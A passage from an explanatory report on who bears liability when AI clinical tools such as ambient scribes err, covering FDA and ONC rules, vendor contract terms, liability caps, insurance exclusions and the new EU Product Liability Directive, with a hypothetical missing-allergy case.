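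The case is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. Its sepsis model depends heavily on dictated notes, whereas many such tools rely mostly on vital signs and laboratory results. The risk will grow if hospitals adopt models that use the whole chart.

### Who is in a position to monitor

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers to monitor AI systems because hospitals cannot easily find flaws in software they cannot inspect. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

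An integrator can detect changes in a tool's error rate that a single clinic would miss, but it would not learn which patients were harmed, as a hospital would. If an update raised the share of allergies that an AI scribe omits from 1% to 2%, a clinic that hears about 100 allergies a month would expect two omissions instead of one and could not tell the change from chance. An integrator whose customers hear about 100,000 would expect 2,000 instead of 1,000, though it would have to check notes against recordings to count them.

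Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization is an example of a customer monitoring its vendors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the share to 84%. Medicare could make this comparison because it kept both the AI's answers and the reviewers'. A hospital that saves only the signed note cannot.

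### What the FDA can require

The FDA regulates medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. A device's maker is responsible to the agency for the finished product, including parts it bought. The FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, require the maker to evaluate its suppliers and check what they deliver. Where applicable, the maker must also have suppliers agree in writing to notify it before they make significant changes to what they supply. The rules do not bind component suppliers.

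Device makers must also report failures, and normally have 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. No comparable federal duty covers an ambient scribe's errors, although some states require hospitals to report serious medication errors whatever the cause.

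Much software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

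In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The FDA will now not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate," according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of the FDA's examples, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnosis, for the radiologist to revise and finalize.

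The doctor's review makes the doctor the easiest person to sue and also helps keep the developer out of FDA oversight. A developer that says doctors check everything benefits in both ways, whether or not the doctors have time to check.

### The FDA's framework for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The paper would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A general cardiovascular risk score would rank low on independence, while software that prescribed a drug by itself would rank high. The paper is for discussion only and changes no policy. Comments closed on October 19.

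The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would leave the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, even if another company made the model inside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asked how makers can detect and respond to updates by model vendors, for example through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which a vendor could describe its model's design and training data and its own commitments to announce updates. Device makers could cite the file with the vendor's permission. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA recognized vendors' "limited incentive to disclose."

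Another question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, favors the exchange because a study before launch tests one fixed version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But patients treated before monitoring finds a fault would bear the extra risk. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

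Current rules fit poorly with models that change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the quality rules require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, but a generative model's performance can drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

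Even a final framework would not cover every tool described here. Innolitics notes that the FDA paper treats documentation tools as possibly outside device regulation, so most ambient scribes would probably remain outside it, as they are now.

### The end of the model card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programs, so vendors have a strong reason to seek certification.

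Since January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users a list of 31 "source attributes," often called a model card. The list includes who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and what its known limits are. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applied only to tools supplied with the certified software, so a hospital that bought a sepsis model separately had no right to its card.

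In October 2026 ONC removed both requirements in a final rule known as HTI-5, effective December 28. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends ONC's checks on how developers monitor their models for drift. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

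Most public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and supervise tools, not doctors at the bedside. That seems right, because a purchasing committee needs a vendor's promises in writing to compare them with the results. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak for decision-support software that is not a device. Hospitals can still ask for the same information, but small ones may lack the bargaining power to get it.

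### The anti-discrimination duty on providers

45 CFR 92.210, part of the rules implementing the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, prohibits providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools." Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule.

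The duty falls on the provider, even though the developer chose the inputs. When OCR judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what the developer told the hospital about the tool. The model cards listed any use of demographic data, so HTI-5 removes one of the easiest ways for a hospital to meet this duty, which remains in force.

The rule fits scribes badly. HHS did not intend it to cover purely administrative tools, and a vendor could argue that note-writing software does not support clinical decisions. A speech model that mistranscribes patients with certain accents also does not take national origin as an input, so a hospital that checks only for tools using that input would miss it. A patient whose words were mistranscribed might still argue that the hospital had broken the general ban, but she would first have to show that the rule covers the scribe.

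### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, which cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and keep checking it after installation, more closely if it affects care directly.

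The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related errors confidentially, for example to patient safety organizations, which collect such reports so that hospitals can learn from each other. Federal law generally keeps these reports out of lawsuits. Hospitals may be more candid as a result, but an injured patient usually cannot use a report to show that the hospital knew about a problem. Filing a report does not make her medical record or other original documents secret.

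The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives more detailed advice in its April 2026 guide. It advises hospitals to rank each tool by how much harm a failure could do. Software that supports a clinician's decision ranks as medium, and an AI triage system as high. The council also advises hospitals to get advance notice of updates, test them in a separate environment before they affect patients, be able to return to the previous model, and plan incident response with vendors.

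Neither document is binding, but a jury may still hear about it. In *Darling*, the case about the college football player's leg, the court allowed accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. A patient could use the 2025 guidance in the same way against a hospital that never checked its AI scribe after installing it, although the hospital could reply that the guidance was voluntary and recent.

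### The Texas case against Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general can act against a developer that misleads its customers, even if the developer's product is not a medical device. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time.

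Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its accuracy claims were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. It must also tell customers about its training data, its products' limits and foreseeable misuse.

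A very low rate of severe errors is hard to prove. If reviewers read 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would need to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

The settlement requires one company to disclose much of what many companies had to disclose in model cards. It did not depend on a patient having been injured, and no patient received anything from it. A developer that advertises no accuracy figures would give an attorney general less to challenge, so this kind of enforcement may lead some companies to promise less instead of testing more.

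### When a model vendor changes its model

No federal rule appears to require a model vendor to tell hospitals that it has changed a model. The FDA's quality rules put the burden on the device maker, which has to secure notice from its suppliers. HIPAA does not regulate the accuracy of a vendor's output, and the certification rules never applied to a model vendor that did not sell certified software. Regulators therefore reach the chain unevenly:

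| Company | Who can act against it directly | What nobody requires of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | OCR, Medicare and state licensing agencies | Routine testing of a scribe |
| Maker of an AI device | FDA | Little, within the approved use |
| Integrator of a scribe | OCR over PHI; attorneys general over misleading claims | Monitoring accuracy or reporting errors |
| Model vendor | OCR over PHI it handles; attorneys general over misleading claims | Announcing changes to hospitals |
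| Cloud host | OCR over PHI | Checking what the model writes |
| Publisher of a free speech model | Attorneys general, if it misleads users | Warning the companies that downloaded it |

The publisher of a free model is the least supervised company in the table. It handles no PHI, has no customers, and may not know that a hospital depends on its model. A downloaded model at least stays the same until the integrator replaces it, whereas a model on the vendor's servers can change without the integrator doing anything, unless the vendor lets customers stay on a fixed version.

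Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether a maker could detect unannounced changes by running the same test every night and comparing the results. An integrator could do this for a scribe with recordings of simulated visits, including one in which a pregnant woman mentions an aspirin allergy. The test would need no real patient data, so the integrator could keep every result.

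## How contracts and insurance decide who pays

If an integrator's nightly test shows that a model has become worse, the integrator's right to any money from the model vendor depends on their contract. Contracts also help determine how much of a patient's award each company ends up paying. Each contract binds only the two companies that signed it, and the hospital usually has no contract with the model vendor.

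### Warranties, disclaimers, caps and indemnities

A warranty is a promise about the product. If an integrator warrants that its scribe will work as documented and it does not, the hospital can claim for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. The law automatically adds some warranties to a sale of goods, such as a promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, and courts sometimes apply the same rules to software.

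A disclaimer takes warranties away. American commercial law generally requires sellers to make disclaimers conspicuous, so many contracts print them in capital letters.

A liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. Most contracts with a cap also exclude "consequential" losses, meaning knock-on losses such as lost profits. Lawyers can argue about whether a hospital's payment to an injured patient is a direct or consequential loss. If it is consequential, the hospital may recover none of it, however high the cap.

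An indemnity clause is a promise to pay the other side's losses from specified claims, usually including its legal costs. Either side can make this promise. An integrator might agree to indemnify a hospital if patients' data leaks from the integrator's servers, and the hospital might agree to indemnify the integrator if a doctor misuses the scribe.

### What model vendors' terms provide

Model vendors sell to health care companies while disclaiming responsibility for care. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, state that the company does not intend its services for the "diagnosis or treatment" of health conditions. They also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its output and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it. That wording resembles the legal test that keeps decision-support software from being classified as a medical device, so it may help OpenAI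 with the FDA as well as in court.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service "in clinical practice" or to give medical advice. An integrator that built a medical scribe on that service would probably breach its contract from the first day. Google's cloud business also sells Google's models, under separate terms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows AI recommendations about diagnosis or treatment only if a qualified person reviews them before they reach the patient. That person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the recommendation, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. The policy exempts internal drafting and summarizing, so these rules probably don't cover an AI scribe that only writes notes, but they probably would if it also suggested a dose.

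Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a component called HealthScribe that other companies can build into their own AI scribes. AWS warns that the results "might not always be accurate" and that customers should not use them to "fully automate clinical documentation workflows." Those companies have to build in a step where clinicians review each note.

OpenAI gave integrators more duties in the November 2024 version of its healthcare addendum, which contains its BAA. The integrator must test the service's accuracy in its own product, tell hospitals about the output's limits, make sure that only trained and qualified people use the service for health care, and sign a written agreement with each hospital. The job of catching errors therefore passes from the vendor to the integrator, then to the hospital, and finally to the doctor. The woman with the aspirin allergy could not enforce any of these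 promises, but her lawyer could use them as evidence that the integrator knew it had to test the scribe.

The two vendors' financial terms are similar. The OpenAI column below combines the healthcare addendum with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general business agreement, and the other column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Works broadly as documented; no promise that output is accurate | None; accuracy expressly disclaimed |
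| Liability cap | A year's fees; under the healthcare addendum, $1 million or three years' worth of fees at the current rate, whichever is greater | A year's fees |
| Vendor indemnifies the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies the vendor for | Claims related to the customer's own applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks certain rules |
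| Does the cap limit indemnities? | No | No |

The model vendor would probably have to pay if a novelist sued a scribe company because a note copied her book. But if a patient sued the vendor because a note omitted her allergy, OpenAI's general agreement would make the scribe company pay, with no cap on the amount. Anthropic's equivalent term is narrower, although Anthropic could argue that a claim over a faulty note relates to the transcript, which is the customer's input.

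The caps also apply to lost data. An integrator whose customers' transcripts leaked from OpenAI could recover up to $1 million under the healthcare addendum, or more if it spent more than about $333,000 a year. By comparison, Labcorp agreed to pay $35 million to patients after the breach at its debt collector.

Anthropic's liability cap covers negligence and defective-product claims too, so an integrator cannot avoid it by suing on those grounds. The hospital never agreed to the cap and is not bound by it. But both vendors' terms protect a company's "affiliates and licensors." If an integrator used similar wording in its contract with the hospital, and a court read it to include the model vendor, the hospital's claims against the vendor could be limited even though the two had never dealt with each other.

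### "Hold harmless" clauses in health-record contracts

Hospitals accepted terms like these long before modern AI. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and David Kreda, a software designer, criticized hospitals' contracts for electronic health records. In a hold harmless clause, one side promises not to hold the other responsible for certain losses. Koppel and Kreda found that these clauses left vendors virtually "liability-free," even if clinicians had followed the vendor's instructions exactly, according to a summary by Penn Medicine, the health system of Koppel's university.

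The vendors reasoned that because they could not practice medicine, clinicians should identify and correct the software's mistakes. They took the phrase "learned intermediary" from the doctrine on warnings and applied it in their contracts to faults in the product itself. Koppel and Kreda gave examples of faults that clinicians might not notice. One program confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses, and another wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. In a third case, a trauma team caught software miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

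Most of the contracts also prohibited hospitals from disclosing software faults, even to other hospitals using the same product. A hospital could then be liable for missing a fault that another hospital had already found but was not allowed to disclose.

Koppel and Kreda would not make vendors pay for misuse by clinicians or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance, and they warned against weakening vendors' incentive to innovate. They proposed giving the bodies that inspect hospitals more power over contract terms, and asked medical associations to declare blanket hold-harmless clauses inconsistent with professional practice.

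The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, soon took a similar position, calling such clauses unethical, according to Aller and Weiner's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011). Its task force published the position in *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors* (Goodman, Berner and colleagues). The task force included Koppel, but also employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens, which both sold health software, so the criticism did not come only from the vendors' opponents.

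In 2015 reporters obtained 11 health-record contracts from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida, and all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. In 2016 Congress barred developers of certified health software from restricting what customers say about its safety. The law left developers free to limit their liability, and the ban does not cover a scribe company that sells no certified software.

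### What data on AI contracts show

The best-known recent figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts and therefore benefits if buyers worry about unfair ones. The lawyer Olga Mack received limited, anonymized access to its data. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for software sold as an online service. A 2025 article from Law Journal Newsletters supplies the ordinary-software figure in the last row:

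| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer for intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |

Liability caps are only slightly more common in AI contracts than in other software contracts. The bigger difference is that AI vendors promise less. A hospital may therefore have trouble showing a breach of contract after an AI tool fails, and if it has no claim, the size of the cap will not matter.

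The figures cover AI vendors in general, and a hospital may negotiate better terms than a vendor's standard contract offers. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* reports that most ordinary software contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, but that there is no settled norm for AI-specific clauses. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract software, lists accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations among the terms buyers and sellers still dispute.

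### Dividing a $3 million award

Suppose the woman with the aspirin allergy wins $3 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital and its doctor, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the model vendor. The hospital pays the integrator $400,000 a year, and their contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees. This example assumes that the cap covers any claim by the hospital to make the integrator pay part of the award, which in practice would depend on the cap's wording. It also assumes that state law lets the jury assign fault to the model vendor even though nobody can collect from it, perhaps because it is a foreign company that American courts cannot reach.

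Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one liable party. If she collects all $3 million from the hospital, the hospital can then seek the integrator's 30% share, or $900,000, but the cap limits this to $400,000. The hospital, which was half at fault, therefore bears $2.6 million, or 87% of the award. Without the cap it would bear $2.1 million, because it would still have to cover the model vendor's share.

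Other states make each party pay only its own share. The hospital would then pay the woman $1.5 million and the integrator would pay her $900,000, so she would receive $2.4 million and lose the model vendor's $600,000. If the integrator were also insolvent, she would receive $1.5 million, half of the jury's award. Many states combine the two rules. California, for example, makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but liable only for their own shares of damages for pain and suffering.

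If the hospital had also promised to indemnify the integrator for any claim arising from the use of the scribe, the hospital would bear the whole $3 million under joint and several liability, because it would have to reimburse anything the integrator contributed. Where each party pays its own share, the integrator would pay the woman $900,000 and then recover it from the hospital.

| Rule and contract | Patient receives | Hospital and doctor bear | Integrator bears |
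|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, no cap | $3 million | $2.1 million | $900,000 |
| Joint and several, $400,000 cap | $3 million | $2.6 million | $400,000 |
| Joint and several, hospital indemnifies integrator | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| Own share only | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| Own share only, integrator insolvent | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| Own share only, hospital indemnifies integrator | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | Nothing |

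The hospital could contest the indemnity. Many courts require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, and a general promise about "use of the scribe" might not be clear enough.

If American courts could hold the model vendor liable, its contract with the integrator would also affect who pays. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the vendor could pay its $600,000 and recover it from the integrator, which would then bear $1.5 million. If the hospital's promise was broad enough to cover that loss too, the hospital would again pay everyone's share.

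### Why the cap does not bind the patient

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The cap limits what the hospital can claim from the integrator, but the woman never accepted it. In states where each party pays only its own share, the integrator therefore owes her its full $900,000. In a state with joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $3 million from the integrator. The integrator could then recover the hospital's $1.5 million share but would bear the rest, nearly four times its cap. Some states would divide the missing vendor's share between the hospital and the integrator. Her lawyers would probably still go to the hospital, which is more likely to have the money.

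A hospital could not easily avoid liability for negligence by having a patient sign a waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient entering a university hospital had signed such a release. California's supreme court refused to enforce it, partly because a person who needs treatment has little choice about signing. Courts in many other states also reject these releases for medical care.

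Contracts can still weaken a patient's case by recording who was supposed to do what. In the *Sampson* case, HeartWise's license helped show that interpreting the heart tests was the doctors' task. But a company cannot remove its own duties to a patient by assigning them to someone else in a contract. Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* that contracts "do not displace legal duties."

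### The dispute over caps

Vendors defend liability caps by arguing that their fees are small relative to the risk. If a model vendor earned two cents for drafting each note, it would need the revenue from 30 million notes to pay a $600,000 share of one award. The vendor also cannot see the patient or control how a hospital uses the draft. A single faulty update could affect thousands of patients at once, so the possible loss has no clear upper limit. According to Law Journal Newsletters, vendors also argue that firm warranties are hard to honor because models are probabilistic and keep changing.

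Hospitals answer that capping liability changes who pays for a loss without reducing it. The hospital cannot inspect or repair the model, while the vendor and the integrator can. A company that owes at most a year's fees has less reason to spend money on preventing rare but serious errors. The hospital also earns little from one clinic visit, and no contract caps what it owes the patient, although many states cap some malpractice damages by law. A vendor that took on more of the risk could spread the cost over all its customers by raising its price slightly.

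Both arguments are reasonable, but for different companies. The fee argument is strongest for a model vendor that sells the same model for thousands of purposes. It is weaker for an integrator, which chose to sell to hospitals, sets its prices for that market and can test its product on medical conversations.

A negotiated contract can fall between the two positions. Morgan Lewis recommends dividing responsibility by cause. For example, the vendor would answer for design defects, inaccurate output and missing updates, and the hospital for poor data or misuse. The firm also suggests considering exceptions to the liability cap for patient-safety events and data breaches. Dividing liability by cause works only if someone can establish the cause, so a hospital that negotiates such a clause should also require the integrator to keep the prompts and drafts.

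National Law Review advises customers to seek an indemnity that covers the vendor's subcontractors and, if possible, inaccurate output. It expects some vendors to refuse to cover inaccuracy, and suggests that customers use the refusal to negotiate for better error detection or human review. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello urges health systems to use a "buyer's market" to bargain for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that the disclaimers in its terms of use won't apply. Large health systems can try this, but a small practice that clicks "I agree" on a website has much less chance of getting such terms, and an integrator is in a similar position with a large model vendor.

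### What insurance policies cover

An indemnity from a company without money is worth little, as Labcorp's experience with its bankrupt debt collector suggests. Hospitals therefore often require vendors to carry insurance. Morgan Lewis lists cover for cyber incidents, malpractice claims and technology errors. These policies cover different losses, and a faulty scribe note can fall between them:

| Policy | Who usually buys it | What it usually covers | Likely gap after a faulty note |
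|---|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | Doctors and hospitals | Injuries from professional care | Losses taken on by contract, such as an indemnity |
| Cyber | Hospitals and vendors | Breach investigation, notices to patients, lawsuits over data, lost income | Physical injury |
| Technology errors and omissions | Vendors | Customers' financial losses from faulty software | Physical injury, unless the insurer adds it |
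| General liability | Most businesses | Physical injury and property damage | Professional services; generative AI, if the insurer excludes it |

Malpractice insurance is the most useful of these for the hospital. A doctor who signs a note without noticing a missing allergy has made a mistake in professional care, and using software to draft the note does not obviously change that. However, a common limit for an American doctor is $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, so the hospital's own insurance or reserves would have to cover most of a $3 million award.

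The indemnity in the example could leave the hospital worse off than the award itself. Malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that the insured accepted only by contract, so the insurer might pay the hospital's own share but refuse the integrator's $900,000, which the hospital owes only because of the indemnity. A hospital should ask its insurer whether the policy covers such an indemnity before signing one.

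Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating a data breach and sending letters to patients. It may also cover regulators' fines where state law allows. Insurers often ask applicants about their security measures and may contest a claim if the answers were false. A vendor that falsely said it used multifactor authentication could lose its coverage when its customers need the vendor to pay.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

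Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest of them to a general liability policy does not pay for physical injury, property damage or certain other harms arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and management liability policies. It applies to almost any use of AI by the insured business.

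Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive together. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. But a model used by a thousand hospitals may make the same mistake in all of them on the same day, and insurers have little past data for estimating the cost.

These exclusions affect integrators more than doctors. A company whose whole product is generative AI would have little general liability cover left, and its technology policy may not cover physical injury. The integrator in the example might then have to pay $900,000 itself. A small company might go bankrupt instead. In a state where each party pays only its share, the woman would then receive $1.5 million.

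A contract that requires the integrator to carry "$5 million in general liability insurance" can still leave injuries caused by AI uninsured, because an insurer can sell a policy of that size with an AI exclusion. The certificate that vendors usually give customers shows the type and amount of insurance but often omits the exclusions. The hospital needs to see the policy itself, or to require in writing that the policy covers injuries caused by the AI product. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures, and some vendors have begun to insure their own tools.

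Malpractice insurers as a group do not appear to have followed with AI exclusions by early December 2026. That would be hard because four in five doctors in the AMA's survey already use AI, and a broad exclusion could remove cover from every visit recorded by an AI scribe. Malpractice insurers also have few losses to react to. The head of The Doctors Company has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI.

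Individual policies can still differ, and many do not mention AI, so it may be unclear whether they cover it until someone makes a claim. An insurer might dispute cover for a tool the hospital had not approved, or for software that acted without a clinician, arguing that no insured professional provided the care. Brenner and colleagues advise clinicians to check their professional liability cover for relevant exclusions.

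Doctors should repeat that check at every renewal. Most malpractice policies for doctors are "claims-made," so the policy in force when the patient claims is the one that pays. If a doctor signed a faulty note in 2026 and her insurer added an AI exclusion in 2027, she could have no cover for a claim made in 2028.

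## European law and American proposals for sharing liability

Contracts and insurance move losses between companies, but the law determines who must compensate the patient. The European Union (EU) recently rewrote its rules on defective products. American doctors, hospitals and device makers disagree over how US law should change.

### The new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability directive and covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into their national law. A patient cannot sue a company under the directive itself, so if her country is late, she has to rely on its old law. Products already on sale by then also stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under those rules.

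Article 4 of the new directive explicitly includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside any business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for it.

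Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Makers can no longer defend themselves by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

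Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective. The component maker has a defense if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the instructions it received. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in Europe. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable.

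Articles 9 and 10 deal with evidence. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

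### The missing allergy in Europe

Suppose the pregnant woman's visit takes place in an EU country that has adopted the directive, with a scribe first sold there in 2027. She can sue the integrator without arguing over whether the scribe is a product. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so the integrator could still argue that her complaint is about the note and not the software. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), a reader was injured after following an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A scribe is different because its function is to record what people say, and it fails to do so when it leaves out an allergy.

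The integrator would then say that it told doctors to check every draft. That instruction could affect whether the scribe counts as defective, since courts consider how the maker presents a product. But they also consider foreseeable use, and it is foreseeable that a busy doctor will miss an omission. If the scribe was defective, Article 13 does not let the integrator pay less on the ground that the doctor also made a mistake.

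Her claim against the model vendor depends on which step failed. If the model left out an allergy that was in the transcript, she can argue that the component was defective. If the integrator instructed the model to keep notes under 100 words, the vendor has a defense. American law reaches a similar result through the component-part doctrine, but in Europe the vendor has to prove that the integrator was at fault.

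The disclosure rule would help her get the prompt and the draft, but it covers only evidence the company still has. A vendor that deletes everything after answering probably has not refused to disclose anything. She could then ask the court to presume a defect because the deletion made it excessively difficult for her to prove one. The directive does not settle how courts should treat routine deletion.

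| Question | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scribe a product? | Courts differ | Yes |
| Must she prove carelessness? | Yes, if a court treats the scribe as a service | No |
| What if she cannot show how the software failed? | She often loses | The court may have to presume a defect or causation |
| Does the doctor's mistake reduce what the integrator owes her? | Yes, in states where each party pays its own share | No |
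| Who is responsible for the free speech model inside the scribe? | Usually the integrator | The integrator, if the publisher had no commercial purpose |
| How long does she have? | Often two or three years | Three years from when she could reasonably have known of the injury, the defect and the company's identity, and normally no more than ten years after the sale |

American litigants already have broad rights to demand each other's documents, so the disclosure rule would change less for them than for Europeans. The presumptions in Article 10 would matter more, because they address cases where patients can show that software failed but cannot identify the flaw, as happened to many American patients in Mello and Guha's review.

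A European patient's claim against the doctor or hospital would still fall under national law, which usually requires fault. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, by Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), liability would probably rest mainly on professional negligence when a clinician follows an obviously implausible output, and on the institution's responsibility when it introduced a tool without testing, training or monitoring. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The patient therefore has a new advantage in a claim against the software companies but not in one against the hospital.

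### What AI suppliers owe each other

The directive gives the woman a claim after an injury. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, is meant to prevent injuries by making companies in a chain share information. Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. In *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues (2026) explain that software used for diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment. A scribe that only writes notes may not need one, but a scribe that also suggested a diagnosis probably would.

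The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and each supplier of an AI component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. A device maker would therefore have a legal basis for asking a model vendor about updates, whereas the FDA's quality rules bind only the device maker. Publishers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

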